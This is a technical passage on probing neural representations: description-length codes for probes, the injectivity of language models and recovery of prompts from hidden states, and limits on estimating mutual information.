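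Mutual information still limits how much the representations can shorten the code. If Alice ignores them and uses only the label frequencies, she needs about n × H(T) bits. Voita and Titov show that no scheme can save more than n × I(T;R) of these on average. High mutual information is therefore necessary for a short code but not sufficient, because the predictor itself may take many bits to encode.

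### A price list for the two-bit example

In the two-bit example, the label is X1, representation A is (X1, X2) and representation B is (X1 xor X2, X2). A predictor that gives a definite answer is a function from two bits to one, and there are sixteen such functions. Six use at most one input: the two constants, the two that return one input unchanged, and the two that return its opposite. The other ten, including xor, need both inputs. Suppose Alice and Bob agree in advance on a codebook that assigns a 3-bit codeword to each of the six and a 6-bit codeword to each of the ten.

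Such a codebook works only if no codeword is the beginning of another, since otherwise Bob could not tell where a codeword ends. Six of the eight 3-bit strings, 000 to 101, can stand for the six simple functions. The other two, 110 and 111, each begin eight 6-bit strings, which leaves sixteen strings for the ten remaining functions. More generally, the Kraft inequality shows that a set of codeword lengths is possible exactly when the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all codewords is at most 1, where L is a codeword's length in bits. Here the sum is 6/8 + 10/64, or about 0.906.

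Now Alice sends 100 labels. With A, the label is the first coordinate, so she sends the 3-bit codeword for that function and Bob computes every label from it. With B, she sends the 6-bit codeword for xor, and Bob can again compute every label. Without a representation, the labels are 100 fair coin flips, so Alice must send 100 bits. Linear V-information is the same for B as for no representation, but the two-part code uses 94 fewer bits with B.

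The 3-bit gap between A and B is the same for any number of labels, so it amounts to 0.03 bits per label for 100 labels and 0.000003 bits per label for a million. As the data grow, the saving per label approaches the mutual information, 1 bit, with either representation. Description length therefore matches Shannon's measure in the long run and differs from it only in how many extra bits Alice uses.

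The gap also comes entirely from the codebook. If Alice and Bob gave all sixteen functions codewords of the same length, each codeword would be 4 bits long, and the labels would take 4 bits with either A or B. Re-encoding A as B only shuffles the four possible inputs, which in turn shuffles the sixteen functions, so a codebook with equal lengths cannot favour either representation. A codebook that gave xor 3 bits and the single coordinates 6 would make the description shorter with B. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that a codeword of L bits corresponds to a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Giving a single coordinate 3 bits and xor 6 therefore means considering the single coordinate eight times as likely before seeing any data.

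### The variational code

A neural probe has thousands or millions of weights in place of sixteen functions. Alice and Bob can agree on a prior density α over the weights, but the density at an exact point is not a probability, so Alice also has to round the weights to some precision ε. For m weights θ, the cost of the predictor is then

−log₂(α(θ) εᵐ)

This is wasteful, because Alice sends every weight to the same precision, including those that hardly affect the predictions. The variational code charges less for weights that can be vague. Training produces a distribution β over the weights instead of a single setting, and the description length is

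L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ q_θ(tᵢ|rᵢ)]

where E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The KL divergence is the price of the probe, and the other term is the average price of the labels given the probe.

Voita and Titov justify the KL term by the bits-back argument. Alice draws the weights at random from β, using the digits of another message she wants to send as her source of randomness. She sends the weights in −log₂(α(θ) εᵐ) bits, then the labels. Bob now has everything Alice trained on, so he repeats her training and obtains β. From β and the weights he works out which random digits she used, and so recovers −log₂(β(θ) εᵐ) bits of the other message, which Alice no longer has to send separately. Subtracting these from the bits used to send the weights cancels the precision ε and leaves log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), whose average over β is the KL divergence.

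Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that has to be 1, give or take 0.1, takes 3.3 bits to describe, or 6.6 bits if it has to be within 0.01. A weight that can stay as uncertain as the prior needs no bits. Training minimises the sum of both terms, so it makes a weight more precise only when the better predictions save more bits than the extra precision adds. Voita and Titov used a prior from earlier work on compressing networks that favours weights of zero, and their training removes whole units that save fewer bits than they take to describe.

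### The online code

The online code transmits the probe without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, learning algorithm and random seed, and split the data into blocks ending after n₁, n₂, …, n_S = n labels.

Alice sends the first n₁ labels with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both of them then train a probe on those n₁ examples. Because they use the same algorithm, seed and data, they get the same probe, q₁. Alice encodes the second block with q₁, and Bob decodes it. They train a new probe, q₂, on everything sent so far, use it for the third block, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

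L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ qₛ(tᵢ|rᵢ)

where s runs from 1 to S − 1 and i runs over the labels in block s + 1. Every probe predicts labels that it has not yet seen, so memorising old labels helps only if they are a guide to new ones.

In Voita and Titov's ELMo experiments, the data had 950,028 words and 45 possible tags. The first block was a thousandth of the data, about 950 labels, and took 5.2 kilobits (thousands of bits) to encode regardless of the representation. Each of the ten later blocks roughly doubled the amount sent, so the last block was about half the data, and a probe trained on the other half encoded it.

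Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, relate the online code to the learning curve, which plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. If Alice and Bob retrained after every label, the expected code length would be the area under that curve from zero to n. When a probe learns quickly from a representation, the curve drops early and the area is small. If they retrain only between blocks, the curve becomes a staircase, because Alice encodes each whole block using the probe trained before that block began.

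The area under the learning curve also gives a description length for the probe itself. To get it, Voita and Titov subtract from the area the cross-entropy of the probe trained on all the data, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob had that probe from the start. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the remainder as the area between the learning curve and its final level, and calls a model simple if a learner needs few examples to find it.

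On the two-bit example, an online code gives almost the same lengths as the codebook. Alice and Bob start with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ on each function, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. They predict each label with the weighted average of the functions that fit all the labels so far. The product of the probabilities they assign to the successive labels equals the total starting weight of the functions that fit them all. Once all four pairs of bits have occurred, only one function fits, and the total code length is −log₂ of its starting weight: 2.86 bits for A and 5.86 for B. Each is 0.14 bits shorter than with the codebook because the scaling redistributes the weight of the codebook's unused codewords among the functions.

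### ELMo in kilobits

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and control task. In the control task, each word has one random tag wherever it appears. They used the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, whose selectivity on ELMo's first layer had been only 4.2. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's context-free word vectors. Accuracy is the percentage correct on the test set, and code lengths are in kilobits for the training labels.

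| Layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Variational: real | Variational: control | Online: real | Online: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by 5.6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. The published compression ratios imply that a uniform code would need about 5,100 kilobits, so even the random tags compress a great deal. They compress because a word's tag is unpredictable when the word first occurs but can be learned as the word recurs.

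On layer 0, accuracy and description length give opposite results. The probe is more accurate on the control task's random tags than on the real tags, but the random tags take 104 kilobits more to encode with the variational code and 129 more with the online code. Accuracy is higher on the random tags because a context-free vector identifies the word, and the word fully determines the random tag but not always the real one. The real tags take fewer bits because nouns share features that other words lack, so the probe can learn many real tags at once.

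Part of this result follows from the design of the control task. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags independently, so any code must, on average, use enough bits to specify each distinct word's tag once. If a text had 40,000 distinct words and each random tag carried 4 bits, that would take at least 160 kilobits, however good the representation. For the real tags on layer 0, the minimum grows with the length of the text, because some uncertainty remains at every occurrence of an ambiguous word. With a fixed vocabulary and enough text, the random tags would therefore have the shorter code.

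The variational code also shows how large a probe Alice has to send. Each probe began training with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On representations from layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, or about 40,000 weights. The probe for random tags kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights. Hewitt and Liang had shrunk the hidden layers by hand to make their probes more selective. Here training itself pruned the probes, so no control task was needed to find the smaller one.

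Description length and accuracy both rank layer 1 above layer 2 for parts of speech, while selectivity ranks layer 2 higher. The difference in accuracy is marginal, but layer 2 needs about 20% more bits with either code. This does not settle why layer 1 is better. The random tags also take fewer bits to encode with layer 1, which fits Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that probes on layer 1 benefit from word identity.

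### Ten probes and five seeds

To see how much the results depended on the probe, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with one or two hidden layers and with widths of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 and 50 units. The table gives the lowest and highest code lengths, in kilobits, over the ten settings.

| Layer | Variational: real | Variational: control | Online: real | Online: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
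| 0 | 159–163 | 254–336 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 82–85 | 468–648 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 99–103 | 611–875 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control task in eight of the ten settings and on the real task in the other two, where it had only 50 units per layer. But the real task had the shorter code in all ten. The order of the layers also stayed the same, and the code length for the real tags varied by about 10% at most.

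Voita and Titov conclude that description length makes a search for probe settings unnecessary. Their conclusion is fair for the real task and for the order of the results, but not for the size of the gap between the real and control tasks. On layer 1, the online code for the control task's random tags ranges from 477 to 790 kilobits across probe settings, because narrow probes memorise slowly. The ratio of control to real code length is 5.4 for a probe with two layers of 1,000 units and 8.8 for a probe with one layer of 50.

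The order of the layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, and with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%. The layers' code lengths remained clearly different over five seeds.

### Trained and untrained networks

Probes are also surprisingly accurate on untrained layers. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors of layer 0 but had random weights above them. They used seven tasks, such as naming the type of a phrase, finding the role a phrase plays for a verb, and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary probe and the online code length in kilobits.

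| Task | Accuracy: untrained layer 1 | Accuracy: trained layer 1 | Code: layer 0 | Code: untrained layer 1 | Code: trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency label | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
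| Coreference | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

For parts of speech, the untrained layer is only 2.1 points less accurate than the trained one, but its code is 53% longer. An untrained network usually beats layer 0 because it still mixes the vectors of neighbouring words, so its output contains some context. The trained network arranges that context so that a probe can learn to use it from fewer examples.

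The variational code gave broadly the same results, except in some cases where the figures were close. For coreference on layer 2, the variational codelength was 56.8 kilobits with the trained network and 54.3 with the untrained one, while the online codelengths were 55 and 65. The two codes also give different answers about which trained layer is better for named entities (27 against 30 kilobits with the variational code, 27 against 26 with the online code) and for relations.

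### How much depends on the code?

Description length depends on the choice of code. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a given model can be short under one code and very long under another, as xor is in the two codebooks above. With neural probes, this choice is harder to see. The variational code depends on the prior, and the online code depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and the schedule of blocks. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) accordingly describes the online code length as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

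The description length can depend heavily on the prior. Dividing every coordinate of a representation by 100 leaves linear V-information unchanged, but a weight of 1 ± 0.1 then has to become 100 ± 10. Under the bell-curve prior above, the original weight takes 3.3 bits to describe and the new one takes about 7,300. A prior that treated all scales alike would give both the same description length. An optimiser that moves each weight a small distance at every step would also need many more steps to reach the larger weights, and the online code would grow if training stopped before it reached them.

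The schedule of blocks has a more predictable effect on the description length. Researchers retrain the probe once per block because retraining after every label would be too slow. Suppose that after i examples a probe's loss exceeds its final level by 100/i bits per label. As the data grow from 1,000 to 1,024,000 labels, retraining after each one would give a total of 693 bits above the final level. Blocks that double in size would give 100 bits each, or 1,000 bits. This excess would grow by the same 44% for every learning curve of this shape, so two representations would keep their order, but the increase could be larger for a curve that falls suddenly within a block. Whitney and colleagues add that on small datasets the length also varies with the order of the examples.

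Voita and Titov's main reply is that their two codes give similar results. The variational code counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, while the online code is longer when the probe needs more examples to learn the task, yet the totals for the real tags differ by no more than about 13%. They infer that a small probe and a small amount of data both reflect what they call the strength of the regularity linking representations to labels. The agreement surprised them, because Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had found in 2018 that variational codes compressed the labels of image datasets far worse than online codes. Voita and Titov suggest that the particular variational method used in that study may explain the gap.

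This reply is more convincing for large differences than for small ones. Two codes with such different hidden biases are unlikely to both give the random tags a much longer description length than the real ones by chance. But the ten settings varied only the depth and width of the probe. All used the same optimiser, learning rate, type of prior and blocks, so they leave most of the objection untested. When the two codes rank a pair of representations differently, as they do for coreference on layer 2, description length alone gives no reason to trust either ranking.

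*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) instead considers a family of probes, from simple to complex. For each probe, it averages the probability of the labels over the probe's possible weights, then scores the representation by the highest average. The negative logarithm of this probability is a code length, so the method picks the shortest code. Alice is allowed to choose the probe this way because telling Bob which of 100 probes she chose takes only 7 bits. The score no longer depends on one probe's architecture, though each probe still needs a prior over its weights.

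### Current uses

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends considering description length when weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. In practice, researchers mostly use the online code, which needs only an ordinary probe and some retraining.

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, used description length to study a small version of Chronos-Bolt, Amazon's model for forecasting time series. They fed the model pure sine waves with frequencies between 2 and 250 cycles per second. At five points in its decoder, they trained linear probes to classify each wave's frequency as above or below one of seven thresholds. To avoid retraining, they updated a single probe as new batches arrived, mixing in older examples. They tried 100 combinations of probe settings and kept the one with the shortest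 code.

They reported the share of bits saved compared with a uniform code, 1 − L/L_uniform, which allows comparisons between datasets of different sizes. The saving was close to 100% after each of the four decoder blocks. After the output layer, it was smaller, especially for the low thresholds, and accuracy ranged from 86.1% to 99.5%. A linear probe therefore separates the frequencies more cleanly using the model's internal states than using its final output.

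With random labels, the code was as long as the uniform code or longer. Pagani and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes were not memorising. But if each example has its own random label, even a probe that memorised everything would not shorten the code on average. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by giving all occurrences of a word the same tag, which is why random tags could be compressed with ELMo to a tenth of the uniform code's length or less.

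Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied the online code to explanations instead of internal states. A highlight explanation scores each word of a text by its importance to a language model's answer. In cases where a supplied passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, they tested whether the five highest scores could be used to tell which of the two the model relied on. They reported the online code's length in bits per label and an estimate of mutual information as a share of the label's entropy. They added the code because they thought the mutual information estimate overfits easily and has no penalty for complexity. They averaged over ten random shuffles to reduce the effect of example order.

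The two measures showed similar trends. By the mutual information estimate, scores from deleting one word at a time typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty, while two widely used methods, based on gradients and on attention weights, removed about 9%.

Other researchers want the code to be long. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained encoders to hide attributes such as an author's gender, age or race, and measured how many bits a probe needed to convey the attribute given the encoder's output. A longer code means the attribute is harder for this probe to learn from the number of examples used. The output may still contain the attribute in full, as B contains X1, and someone with a different codebook or more data might recover it.

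## Do a network's layers lose Shannon information, and could a loss be measured?

Each layer of a network computes its output from the previous layer's output, so by the data processing inequality, the mutual information between a layer and the network's input can fall but not rise from one layer to the next. If layers lost much of this information, researchers could rank them by mutual information, even though the measure is unchanged by reversible re-encoding.

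A deterministic layer loses information about a text only when two different texts produce the same output, which is called a collision. A function without collisions is injective. Suppose four sentences are equally likely. If they produce four different vectors, the vector carries 2 bits of information about which sentence it came from. If two of the sentences collide, half the time the vector leaves two sentences possible, and the information falls to 1.5 bits.

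Some components of a language model map different vectors to the same output. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, so two vectors that differ by the same amount in every coordinate come out identical. This loses information about the text only if two different texts produce such a pair of vectors.

### A proof for decoder-only models

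Decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, read a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that collisions, in which two different prompts produce the same last vector in the final layer, have zero probability in these models.

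The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and starting weights drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve. It also assumes that training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and that every component is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series describes it exactly. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, but ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, is not, because it has a corner at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up the activation functions of 18 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all were real-analytic.

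To follow the proof, take two different prompts, s and s′, and write θ for the model's weights. The squared distance between the prompts' last vectors is

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

and the prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. Since h is built from real-analytic functions, it is real-analytic too, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. In a model with just two weights, that set might be a curve in a plane. A point drawn at random from a density has zero probability of landing on the curve.

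One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can make the model pass that token's vector straight through. If they differ earlier, one attention head, a component that copies information between positions, can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Each pair of prompts therefore collides only for a set of weight settings with no volume. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has no volume.

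Training for any fixed number of steps has zero probability of moving the weights onto one of these sets, so the probability of a collision is still zero. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. The factor by which this step scales a small volume around θ is also real-analytic, and it isn't zero everywhere. The step is therefore locally invertible outside a set with no volume. This means it can't map a region with volume to one without, so the weights still have a density after each step.

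The 2020 theorem on BERT assumed that all vectors are unique, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues derive uniqueness from the random starting weights. Their proof does not cover BERT, because BERT's vectors depend on the words on both sides. For decoder-only models, it leads to the same result, that the last vector has exactly as much information about any label as the whole prompt.

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), von Strauss extends the argument to each layer. For a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or collisions have zero probability. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position encodes only the last token and at most its position, so two prompts of equal length that end in the same token collide. From the first layer on, attention can bring in the earlier tokens, so collisions have zero probability. In exact arithmetic,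 these layers therefore all have the same mutual information with the prompt, and with any label.

As von Strauss notes, the theorem's proof does not cover capping the size of gradients, forcing weights into a fixed range, or training in low precision, and engineers commonly do at least some of these. Evidence about actual models therefore has to come from looking for collisions.

### Searching for collisions

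Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection of texts. For each model, they compared the last vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted two vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They found no collisions. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
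|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 for the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, also far above the threshold. The closest prompts inspected were nearly identical pieces of Python code, most differing only in blank lines at the end.

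They then tried to provoke a collision. They took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest to others, added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt in turn, and compared the resulting vectors. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collision. In another test they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is always "dog", so the model can predict it without the passage. In all three models tested, the final layer's vectors at the last position were still at least 3.494 apart.

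These searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and random pairs of ordinary texts are unlikely to be the hardest to tell apart. The searches support the theorem's conclusion for ordinary text but can't establish it for every prompt.

### Recovering the prompt

If the vectors identify the prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SIPIT to do this, using the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that vector. Once it knows the first token, it finds the second in the same way, and so on to the end. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

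This is feasible because the algorithm recovers one token at a time. With Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials, out of about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of that length. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in full, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. On Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 prompts exactly and tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

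The proof concerns the last vector alone, but SIPIT uses the vectors at all positions. It avoids searching through 10⁴⁵ prompts because it can recover the earlier tokens from the earlier vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from the last vector is possible in principle, and leave an efficient method to future work. So the last vector contains the whole prompt in Shannon's sense, but there is still no practical way to recover the whole prompt from it.

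Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 Small, also using the vectors at every position. For each unknown token, they started with an arbitrary input vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model's output matched the known hidden state. Then they tested the closest real tokens in turn. The table shows how often they recovered all ten tokens of a prompt.

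| Setting | Maximum steps | Maximum candidates | Source of prompts | Number of prompts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 100 | 10.0% |
| Fast | 600 | 100 | Web pages | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | Web pages | 450 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | Web pages | 200 | 97.5% |

The high-accuracy setting succeeded 96% of the time on 100 prompts, while SIPIT recovered all of them and was about 47 times faster. The gradient method failed mostly on common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose input vectors lie so close together that a small error in the search leads to the wrong one. Rarer words, names and numbers were easier to recover.

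The three web-page settings used the same model and the same kind of prompt, so the hidden states held the same information in all three. The success rate rose from 35% to 97.5% because the search was more thorough. Someone who had tried only the fast setting could easily have concluded that GPT-2 discards much of its input.

### Rounding, averaging and short summaries

The proof treats each coordinate as a real number with unlimited digits, but computers store only a limited number of digits. The last vector of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, and at 16 bits each it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so an arbitrary prompt needs about 17 bits per token. At a length of 3,900 tokens, well below the model's limit, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must produce the same vector. Nearly all of these prompts are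 gibberish, and the count does not show that any two ordinary texts produce the same vector.

Von Strauss tested rounding on Llama 3 and Qwen models with prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. He found no collisions at the usual 16 bits per coordinate or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Mutual information can measure this loss, which is small. If 1,713 separate pairs collided among 100,000 equally likely prompts, the information about which prompt it was would fall from 16.61 to 16.58 bits.

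He also derives a step size at which rounding is safe. Rounding to multiples of δ moves each of d coordinates by at most δ/2, and so moves the whole vector by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors a distance m apart can't meet if each moves by less than m/2, so there are no collisions as long as

δ < m / √d

where m is the smallest distance between any two vectors. With 4,096 coordinates and a smallest distance of 0.64, any step below 0.01 is safe. A larger step may also be safe, since the condition allows for the worst case. When von Strauss applied it to Llama, he estimated m by the distance to the nearest neighbour that only 1% of prompts fall below. The true minimum can be smaller, so his check is a useful guide but not a guarantee.

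Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 4 bits and found no collisions, and the smallest distances grew. But a model with rounded weights can still compute finely graded vectors, so this result is little evidence of what happens when someone rounds the vectors themselves.

Some prompts produce vectors that are very close together even without deliberate rounding. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that the last vectors of a sequence and of a copy with its last token repeated once more become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, assuming that information about position fades with distance. Attention averages over earlier positions, and one more copy of a token hardly changes an average that already contains many. When a string of ones was about 50 digits long, Gemma 7B's vectors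 for it and for the same string with one more 1 were nearly as close as the number format can represent. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

This is compatible with the injectivity proof, because a distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it. But information that is present in exact arithmetic can be unrecoverable in the number format the model uses. In their searches, Nikolaou and colleagues found that distances levelled off as prompts got longer, but they sampled ordinary text, whereas Barbero and colleagues chose sequences that the theory predicts will be hard to separate.

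Averaging over tokens (mean pooling) can lose information even in exact arithmetic. If each word has one fixed vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average. Suppose the two sentences are equally likely and the label is who did the biting. The three vectors in order have 1 bit of information about the label, but their average has none, so no probe can recover that bit from it. When the vectors depend on context, the two averages will usually differ, and the information may survive in a form that is hard to use.

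A short summary can't hold more information than its own entropy. In the "quick brown fox" test, 10,000 equally likely passages have an entropy of 13.3 bits. The last vectors were all different, so they retain all 13.3 bits. The predicted word is "dog" every time, so saving only that word retains 0 bits about the passage. Mutual information can therefore rank a vector, a coarsely rounded copy and a one-word summary, even where it can't rank two layers.

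### The dispute over compression

Before the proof for language models, researchers had argued about whether networks lose information as they learn. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby trained small networks to sort 4,096 inputs, each 12 binary digits long, into two classes. During training they estimated the mutual information between each hidden layer and the input. This information first rose and then slowly fell, while the layers kept their information about the class. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase compression and argued that it explained why trained networks do well on new examples.

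Andrew Saxe and his co-authors challenged this in 2018. They found that the fall depended largely on the activation function. It appeared with tanh, which squeezes every number into the range −1 to 1, but generally not with ReLU. They also found that networks without compression could still do well on new examples.

Ziv Goldfeld and his co-authors then argued in 2019 that the true mutual information could not have been changing at all. In a deterministic, injective network, every layer determines the input, so I(X;R) = H(X) for an input X. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, this is 12 bits in every layer, before, during and after training. If the input is a continuous quantity, the mutual information is infinite, because each further digit of R reveals a further digit of X. Neither value depends on what the network has learned. (A layer of ReLU units can merge inputs, and then it does lose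 information.)

The estimation method caused the changes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had divided the range of each unit's output into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into. Suppose a unit computes tanh(wx), and x is 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 with equal probability.

| Weight w | Outputs | Bins occupied | Information after binning | True information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462, 0.762, 0.905, 0.964 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
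| 2 | 0.762, 0.964, 0.995, 0.999 | 2 | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | 0.964, 0.999, and two closer still to 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Weights often grow during training, which pushes tanh outputs towards the function's limits. More outputs then share a bin, so the information estimate falls even though the outputs remain distinct. Narrower bins would delay the fall. ReLU has no upper limit, so large outputs do not crowd together near one.

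Adding noise to the outputs before estimating has a similar effect, because noise blurs values that are close together. If the researcher adds it only for the analysis, the result depends on the amount added. Goldfeld and his co-authors instead studied networks with noise inside them during training and use, so later layers received blurred values. Mutual information could then fall, and they traced the fall to the vectors for inputs of the same class moving closer together. The earlier estimates reflected a real change in the arrangement of the vectors, but it wasn't a loss of information in the networks that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had trained.

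Nikolaou and colleagues make the same point about language models, that learning can't work purely by discarding information layer by layer if each layer preserves the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, they compared the vectors for 1,000 different continuations of each of 100 prompts. The average minimum distance between continuations rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the twelfth, while the number of dimensions the vectors effectively occupy fell from 20.8 to 16.4, so the vectors can look compressed without coming closer to colliding.

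Part of that rise in distance may be due to scale, because vectors grow longer with depth in the models von Strauss tested. When he divides the distances by the average vector length, they stay roughly level. He also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and found no steady change in these rescaled distances during training.

### How much information can a sample certify?

If a representation did lose some of its information about the input, researchers would want to measure how much was left. They would want a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound, which is a figure that the true amount is very likely to equal or exceed, whatever distribution the data came from.

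McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a bound of this kind, computed from N samples, can't exceed about ln N nats, or log₂ N bits, except with small probability. This limit holds regardless of the true mutual information or the method used.

To see why, suppose X is a random string of 1,000 bits and Y is a copy of it, so their mutual information is 1,000 bits. If someone instead secretly picks 2²⁷ of these strings, about 134 million, and draws X at random only from those, the mutual information is 27 bits. A researcher who sees 1,000 pairs will find in both cases that Y always matches X and that, more than 99% of the time, no string occurs twice. Because the two samples look the same, a method that must not overestimate the mutual information in the second case can't report much more than 27 bits in the first.

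The exact limit depends on what the researcher knows. Mutual information equals the KL divergence between the distribution p of true pairs and the distribution q of pairs matched at random. Suppose the researcher knows p but has only N samples from q. McAllester and Stratos compare q with a mixture that draws from p once in N times on average:

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p

Since q̃ is never smaller than p/N, the KL divergence between p and q̃ is at most ln N. But when N is at least 2, there is at least a one-in-four chance that N draws from q̃ include none from p, which makes the sample indistinguishable from a sample of q. A reliable method therefore has to stay below ln N for q as well. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit when the researcher has only samples from both distributions. McAllester and Stratos prove a looser limit, 2 ln N +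 5 nats, for a researcher who has only N true pairs.

Voita and Titov's part-of-speech data had 950,028 tagged words. If we treat these as independent samples, ln N is 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits, and the looser limit is about 47 bits. The label is one of 45 tags, so a representation can have at most log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits of information about it. The sampling limit therefore doesn't prevent us from measuring information about parts of speech.

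Information about the whole input is much harder to certify from samples. A prompt of ten tokens drawn at random from Mistral's vocabulary has an entropy of 150 bits. Even under the looser limit, any distribution-free method would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples to certify that much information. The limit does not apply to SIPIT, which uses the model's weights and tests candidates directly instead of inferring the relation from samples.

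McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee. Their estimator fits one model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second cross-entropy from the first. Like the estimated gains of BERT over fastText, the difference can be too high or too low. On artificial data with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2, while six methods based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62.0. The researchers had tuned every method using the true value, which is unknown for real data. On real text, they estimated 120 bits between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For mismatched pairs, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

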